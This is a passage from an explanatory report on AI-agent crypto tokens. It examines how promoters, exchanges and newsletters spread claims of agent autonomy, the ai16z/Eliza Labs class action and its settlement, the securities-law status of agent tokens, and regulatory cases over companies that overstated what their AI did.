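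### People who repeated the claim

Teams didn't have to pay everyone who called their agents autonomous, because token holders and exchanges also stood to gain. Holders wanted the price of their tokens to rise and could post for free, and exchanges earned fees from trades. The BingX exchange's guide *What Is Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)* mentions the growing "AI agent narrative" and then immediately explains how to buy VIRTUAL on BingX. Coinone, a Korean exchange, described Virtuals' GAME framework as helping agents to make their own judgements and act on them. That is defensible, since GAME does let a model choose between actions, but it could easily lead customers to think that people had little to do with the results.

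The affiliate rule of January 2025 gave other companies a direct reason to attract traders. If a trading bot on Telegram handled $10 million of trades in PIP, its owner would get $20,000, only $10,000 less than Mara would. The owner wouldn't need to know how Pip worked or have any contact with Mara.

Newsletters and directories also repeated the claim. Alea Research, which sells subscriptions for $129 a month, called Luna "fully autonomous" and said it had interacted with fans for more than 50,000 hours in its first month of streaming. A month has only about 730 hours, so the figure presumably adds up many viewers' time on the stream. Teng, who was selling the platform, made more modest claims than Alea did about what his agents could do.

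The *Virtuals* entry on the Ethereum project's website says Virtuals' agents "autonomously engage in onchain commerce". The entry names Virtuals as the creator, and the company may have supplied the text, but a reader could still take it as an independent opinion.

Some reporters copied the description of agents as independent. The article on Virtuals' April 2025 fee rules ends with a passage about agents doing business "without human intervention", although the article is about how much money their human creators would get. It first appeared on Metaverse Post, and someone reposted it on a personal blog below an advertisement for Temu coupons. Each copy could earn its publisher a little advertising money, and none added evidence about the agents.

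### Evidence that buyers wanted something else

The Virtuals team linked success to founders who knew about trading and used their real names, which the team took as a sign of commitment. Neither trait should matter much if buyers want software that runs without people. By "success", the team could have meant the quality of the agents instead of the price of their tokens. But two of the three best-known cases fit the pattern of founders using their real names. Shaw Walters was the public face of ai16z and Teng gave interviews about Luna, while aixbt's developer stayed anonymous.

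A named founder and a claim of autonomy can also both help sell a token. The claim "Pip trades by itself" might get a stranger to look at PIP, and seeing that Mara uses her real name might persuade them to buy it. If Mara also has ten years' experience as a trader, the stranger should probably wonder how much of the trading Pip does.

Many buyers wanted amusement more than a serious investment. People who bought GOAT or Fartcoin almost certainly knew the tokens were jokes, and many ai16z wallets seem to have held only a few dollars' worth. Someone who spends $5 on a joke may not care who signs the transactions, but GOAT's holders panicked at the thought that a person had written one post. The joke was that a machine had invented a religion and got rich from it, which was less funny if a person had written the posts.

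*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Ante, who studied 306 projects combining AI and blockchains and put the value of agents on blockchains at $8.6 billion in December 2024. It also cites Mafrur, who argues that decentralised AI is largely an illusion and that people use the tokens mainly to speculate. Mafrur's argument supports the view that many buyers cared more about the future price than about how the software worked. It doesn't show whether they believed the agents were independent, because people can speculate on a claim they think is true.

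Token money also paid for useful work. Walters said that ai16z's treasury helped fund development, and the team gave ElizaOS away, so developers could use it without buying ai16z. Gao and colleagues print a short piece of code that starts an agent using ElizaOS's built-in memory and message handling. Some buyers may have been happy to support this work, though donating would have been more direct.

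Virtuals' fees could support honest developers in the same way. According to Bankless, teams under Genesis could not raise money directly from a launch and relied on a pool containing 12.5% of the tokens and on their share of the trading fee. Suppose Mara spends six months building a free tool that does warn people about scams. If her users never trade PIP, she earns nothing from the fee. She could stop work on the tool, charge for it, or find a way to excite traders.

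## What did courts and regulators make of the claims?

In April 2026, a token buyer sued the team behind ai16z, claiming among other things that people had manually operated its supposedly autonomous AI, AI Marc. A lawsuit can force a team to hand over private messages and server records, which would have been better evidence than outsiders had. But the case settled within four months, and no court ruled on whether AI Marc was autonomous. US regulators have pursued companies for passing off people's work as AI, but none seems to have done so over an agent token.

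### The case against Eliza Labs

Gorka Pikabea, who lives in Spain and is represented by Burwick Law, sued in the federal court for the Southern District of New York (case 1:26-cv-3238). Claim Depot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* lists the defendants as Eliza Labs, Shaw Walters, Sebastian Quinn-Watson, the ai16z DAO and 50 "Does", placeholders for people the plaintiff can't yet name. Pikabea wanted to represent everyone who bought the token between 24 October 2024 and 20 April 2026. Reported filing dates range from 16 to 22 April. Claim Depot's date of 20 April is the most likely, because the buying period apparently ran up to the day he filed.

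A class action made sense because the typical buyer had lost only a few dollars, too little to hire a lawyer over. Pikabea's lawyers identified at least 3,945 wallets with losses. That is about 1% of the ai16z wallets Yu and colleagues counted, so the list was presumably partial.

The plaintiff made six claims. Two were under New York's laws against deceptive business practices and false advertising, and two were under similar laws in California. The others were negligent misrepresentation, meaning careless false statements that people relied on, and unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants kept money they should return. None of the claims required him to prove that the token was a security. Under the New York laws, he didn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive buyers either, only that the advertising misled reasonable people about something important and caused them a loss.

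Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud* reports the allegation that people manually operated an investment system the project had billed as autonomous. The only evidence Claim Depot mentions for this is the Protos report of October 2024. The team's own notes from that week would have helped Pikabea more, because they described trading by AI Marc as a future step.

He therefore had a decent case that "fully managed by Marc AIndreessen" was false at launch. It would have been harder to show that the claim cost buyers money, because the token soared after Protos publicly contradicted the claim and later fell along with nearly every other agent token. The defendants could also have cited the caveats in their FAQ, although a caveat on one page doesn't necessarily excuse a false statement on another.

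Odilitime, the developer who had coordinated work on AI Marc, called the suit meritless. According to ElizaOS (2026), he said the team had code to prove that it had built everything it had committed to. Such code would help answer another of Pikabea's allegations, that the core technology did not exist as described, but it does little to answer the one about manual operation, because a team can write trading software and still make the trades itself.

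Much of the rest of the complaint was about money. In November 2024, Walters wrote on X that the project would not create a new coin. Pikabea alleged that Walters had already been working on one for at least two weeks. When the new token came out on 19 November, an older one with almost the same name fell about 87%. A wallet linked to a partner known as Logan had allegedly sold just before Walters's announcement.

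Pikabea also objected to the project's replacement of ai16z with a new token, ELIZAOS, in late 2025. The Block's *Eliza Labs migrating from 'experimental' ai16z token to elizaOS* presents this as bringing the token's name into line with the platform's new name. But the supply also rose from 1.1 billion tokens to 11 billion. Pikabea alleged that existing holders got only 60% of the new tokens and that the rest went to private investors, the team and entities that the defendants controlled. On those figures, someone with 11 million ai16z, or 1% of the supply, would have received 66 million ELIZAOS, or 0.6% of the new supply.

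If these allegations are true, people made some of the project's most important financial decisions and hid them from buyers. That would be just as bad even if a model had written all of AI Marc's posts.

### The settlement and the end of the token

The project was already running out of money when Pikabea sued. On 12 April, ElizaOS (2026) recorded Walters's announcement that Eliza Labs was shutting down because of poor market conditions, missed revenue targets and a treasury heading towards zero.

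On 4 August, Walters announced that the team had settled by handing over the rest of the treasury and its other funds to a group of token holders. "Their claim was ridiculous, but we didn't have the capital to legally fight it," he wrote, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). The lack of capital is easy to believe, since the treasury had shrunk to about $139,000 by November 2025 and defending a federal class action can cost far more. Defendants who can't afford a trial may settle whether or not they did anything wrong, so the settlement is weak evidence about either the fund or the agent.

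The headline of Le (2026), *ElizaOS Token Collapses After Treasury-Draining Lawsuit Settlement*, overstates the lawsuit's role in emptying the treasury. The treasury had already lost almost everything, and the settlement probably took what was left. If the treasury still held as much as it did in November, and the lawyers took nothing, each of the 3,945 wallets would have received about $35. Nobody has published the amount, so the real payment could be quite different.

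As of 5 August, Castro had found no settlement terms in public filings, only what Walters had written on X. No public report since then appears to show that a judge approved the settlement, and it may not have needed approval. A federal judge has to approve a deal that binds a whole class, because it affects people who may never have heard of the case. But if Pikabea and some other holders settled only for themselves before the court had certified a class, they generally didn't need approval. Other buyers would then keep whatever claims they had.

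Walters declared the token "dead". The foundation was winding down, and holders could expect no buybacks or other support. He said he owned the rights to Eliza and would carry on with the software, but he didn't offer holders a stake in it. He also said he had never sold his ai16z tokens and had taken a modest salary. Castro points out that the insider-trading allegations mostly concerned other people's wallets, so they could stand even if Walters never sold.

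The "dead" token continued to trade. Le put its total value at $2.15 million on 6 August, while The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* gave about $305,000. The lower figure may be for old ai16z tokens that owners never exchanged before the exchange period closed, which had happened by April. By either figure, the token had lost more than 99.9% of its peak value.

Eliza Labs had itself sued X in August 2025, alleging that X got technical information from the company and then suspended its accounts to squeeze out a competitor, according to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk’s X*. That October, a California federal court sent the case to Texas because Eliza Labs had agreed to terms about where it could sue, as Law360's *Eliza Labs, Inc. et al v. X Corporation* (2025) records.

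Another token buyer, Jonathan Beckwith, has sued the founders of Zerebro, one of the 11 projects whose holders' results Yu and colleagues calculated. ABA Journal's *Crypto founder who allegedly staged his death* reports his allegation that they advertised AI technology they didn't have while secretly controlling the supply of tokens. One founder allegedly staged his own death as the price collapsed. Beckwith's claims include fraud, which normally requires proof that the founders knew their statements were false. His complaint is about missing technology rather than people doing an agent's job.

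### Can a token avoid securities law because "the AI does it"?

In the United States, anyone who sells a security to the public must register it or qualify for an exemption. Registration means telling buyers about the business, including who runs it and what could go wrong, which is much of what buyers of agent tokens didn't know.

A token can be a security even if it doesn't look like a share. In *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), the Supreme Court considered a Florida company that sold strips of orange grove along with contracts to look after them. Most buyers lived elsewhere and didn't know how to grow oranges. The Court held that they had bought securities. Under the Howey test, a deal is an investment contract, a type of security, if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

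The Court originally wrote "solely from the efforts of the promoter or a third party", but later courts relaxed this. In a 1973 case about the salesman Glenn W. Turner's businesses, a federal appeals court asked whether other people's efforts were the significant ones, meaning the managerial work that decides whether an enterprise succeeds.

Suppose Mara sells PIP and tells buyers that Pip will grow its treasury by trading. She might argue that PIP can't be a security, because any profit will come from Pip's efforts and a program isn't a promoter or a third party.

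At Howey, the trees produced the oranges, but the company planted and tended the trees and sold the fruit. Mara similarly chose Pip's model, wrote its instructions and pays for its server. If she stops paying, Pip stops trading. She also promotes PIP, and a buyer who expects the price to rise is probably counting on her to continue.

Mara's argument would be stronger if she did all her work before the sale. In *SEC v. Life Partners* (1996), a company sold shares in terminally ill people's life insurance policies. A federal appeals court decided that the shares weren't securities, because the company had chosen the policies before the sale and the investors' profits then depended mostly on when the insured people died. Another appeals court rejected that reasoning in *SEC v. Mutual Benefits* (2005), partly because investors had relied on the company's skill in choosing the policies. If Mara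 finished Pip, locked its code and could never change it again, she could cite *Life Partners*, but the regulator would cite *Mutual Benefits*.

No well-known agent was like that. ai16z was especially far from it, because its developers had not yet built the trader they were promoting. Buyers who wanted AI Marc to make them money were relying on Walters and his colleagues to finish it. The team's best defence against the charge of lying was that it had described autonomous trading as a plan, but that defence would have hurt it under Howey by confirming this reliance. The fund had also pooled people's money for somebody to invest, and its token carried a claim on the assets.

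It is less clear whether other tokens are securities. AIXBT gave holders access to a data terminal, so some buyers wanted to use the terminal, but others must have hoped that the developers' work would raise the token's price. GOAT is the hardest to call a security, because a stranger created it as a joke and it carried no claim on Truth Terminal's assets.

In its *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* of February 2025, the Division of Corporation Finance at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, took the view that selling a memecoin is not selling a security. It was describing coins that people buy for entertainment and speculation, and whose promoters don't pool buyers' money to build a business. GOAT fits that description quite well, but ai16z does not, although many people called it a memecoin. The staff warned that labelling a product a memecoin would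 not protect it if it was really something else.

The statement has no legal force. Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, publicly disagreed with it, arguing that its definition of a meme coin was too vague to be useful. But the agency's chair, Paul Atkins, took a similar position in a November 2025 speech. He said he thought most crypto tokens trading at the time were not securities, and he put tokens based on memes among the "digital collectibles" outside the SEC's remit. He added that tokens sold with promises of managerial work could still fall under securities law until the promoters kept or abandoned those promises.

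This approach would most benefit an agent that nobody needed to run. So a promoter who wants to avoid registration has a reason besides attracting traders to call an agent independent. But proving that the software made every trade wouldn't help a token like ai16z if buyers were still relying on people to build and improve it.

Pikabea may have avoided securities claims because he sued 18 months after the launch, and a buyer generally has one year to sue over the sale of an unregistered security. He would also have had to argue that he bought a security under the Howey test before reaching the question of who operated AI Marc.

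### When people did the AI's work

The US government's clearest case about people doing a program's job is against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. Customers chose an item in an online shop and pressed one button, and the app filled in the delivery and payment details. Saniger told investors that AI did this without human help, except in unusual cases, and raised more than $40 million.

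Federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025, and the SEC also sued him. According to the indictment, he claimed the app completed more than 90% of purchases automatically when the true rate was effectively zero. Hundreds of contractors in the Philippines typed in the orders. The prosecutors allege he hid the real rate from investors and most of his employees.

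Nate's customers had no obvious way to tell whether a program or a person in Manila had typed the address for an order, since the goods arrived either way. An agent's followers have the same problem with its posts and payments. The prosecutors could describe what happened inside the company because they had internal records, including Nate's own measurements of automation. A court could order Virtuals or aixbt's team to produce similar records, if they kept any.

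Saniger's case differs from ai16z in two important ways. Saniger allegedly hid the contractors, whereas the ai16z team disclosed its bot's limits in its notes. Saniger's investors also bought shares in a company, which are clearly securities, so the government did not need to argue about the Howey test.

Regulators can act against a company for overstating what its software does, even if the software does some of the work. In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the SEC found that most orders still needed human help. The SEC didn't impose a fine, citing Presto's cooperation and financial condition among its reasons.

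The SEC's March 2024 case against Delphia, an investment adviser, is closer to the idea of an AI fund manager. Delphia had told people that it used its clients' data in machine learning to choose investments. The SEC found that it had not built this ability, and Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings. As with AI Marc, the advertised system might have arrived eventually, but the company had described it as if it already existed.

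These cases suggest that exact claims are riskier than grand ones. A regulator can check "more than 90% of purchases" against a company's records. "Fully managed by Marc AIndreessen" is also fairly easy to check, because one trade chosen by a person would contradict it. The launch statement's claim of "a high degree of autonomy" is harder to check, because it could describe almost any program that posts on a schedule.

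### Regulators and agent tokens

No regulator seems to have acted against an agent token on the grounds that people were doing the agent's work. Blockport lists trading warnings in South Korea among the responses to ai16z's troubles, but these came from exchanges in DAXA, an industry alliance, not from the government. Coinbase also suspended a type of futures contract linked to the token. Neither the warnings nor the suspension involved a finding about who operated AI Marc.

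The SEC did once challenge a crypto founder who had allegedly pretended that nobody was in charge. In July 2024, it sued Nader Al-Naji, founder of the social network BitClout, over the sale of its token. According to the SEC, he told investors that no company was behind the project, "just coins and code", while he ran it under the name Diamondhands. The SEC also alleged that he told one investor that even "fake" decentralisation tends to confuse regulators.

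The SEC has since dropped the case, according to *SEC Dismisses Fraud Case Against BitClout's Founder Nader Al-Naji* (Miller, 2026). BitClout was not an AI agent, but a ruling could have helped settle how much legal protection founders get by attributing a project to software.

Agencies can act on a false claim about AI without classifying a token as a security. In 2024 and 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, took action against DoNotPay for selling a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. The company paid $193,000. The commission could in principle investigate a paid service that advertises posts "without human interference" in a similar way. It would first have to find out whether the claim was false, which nobody outside the team knows in aixbt's case.
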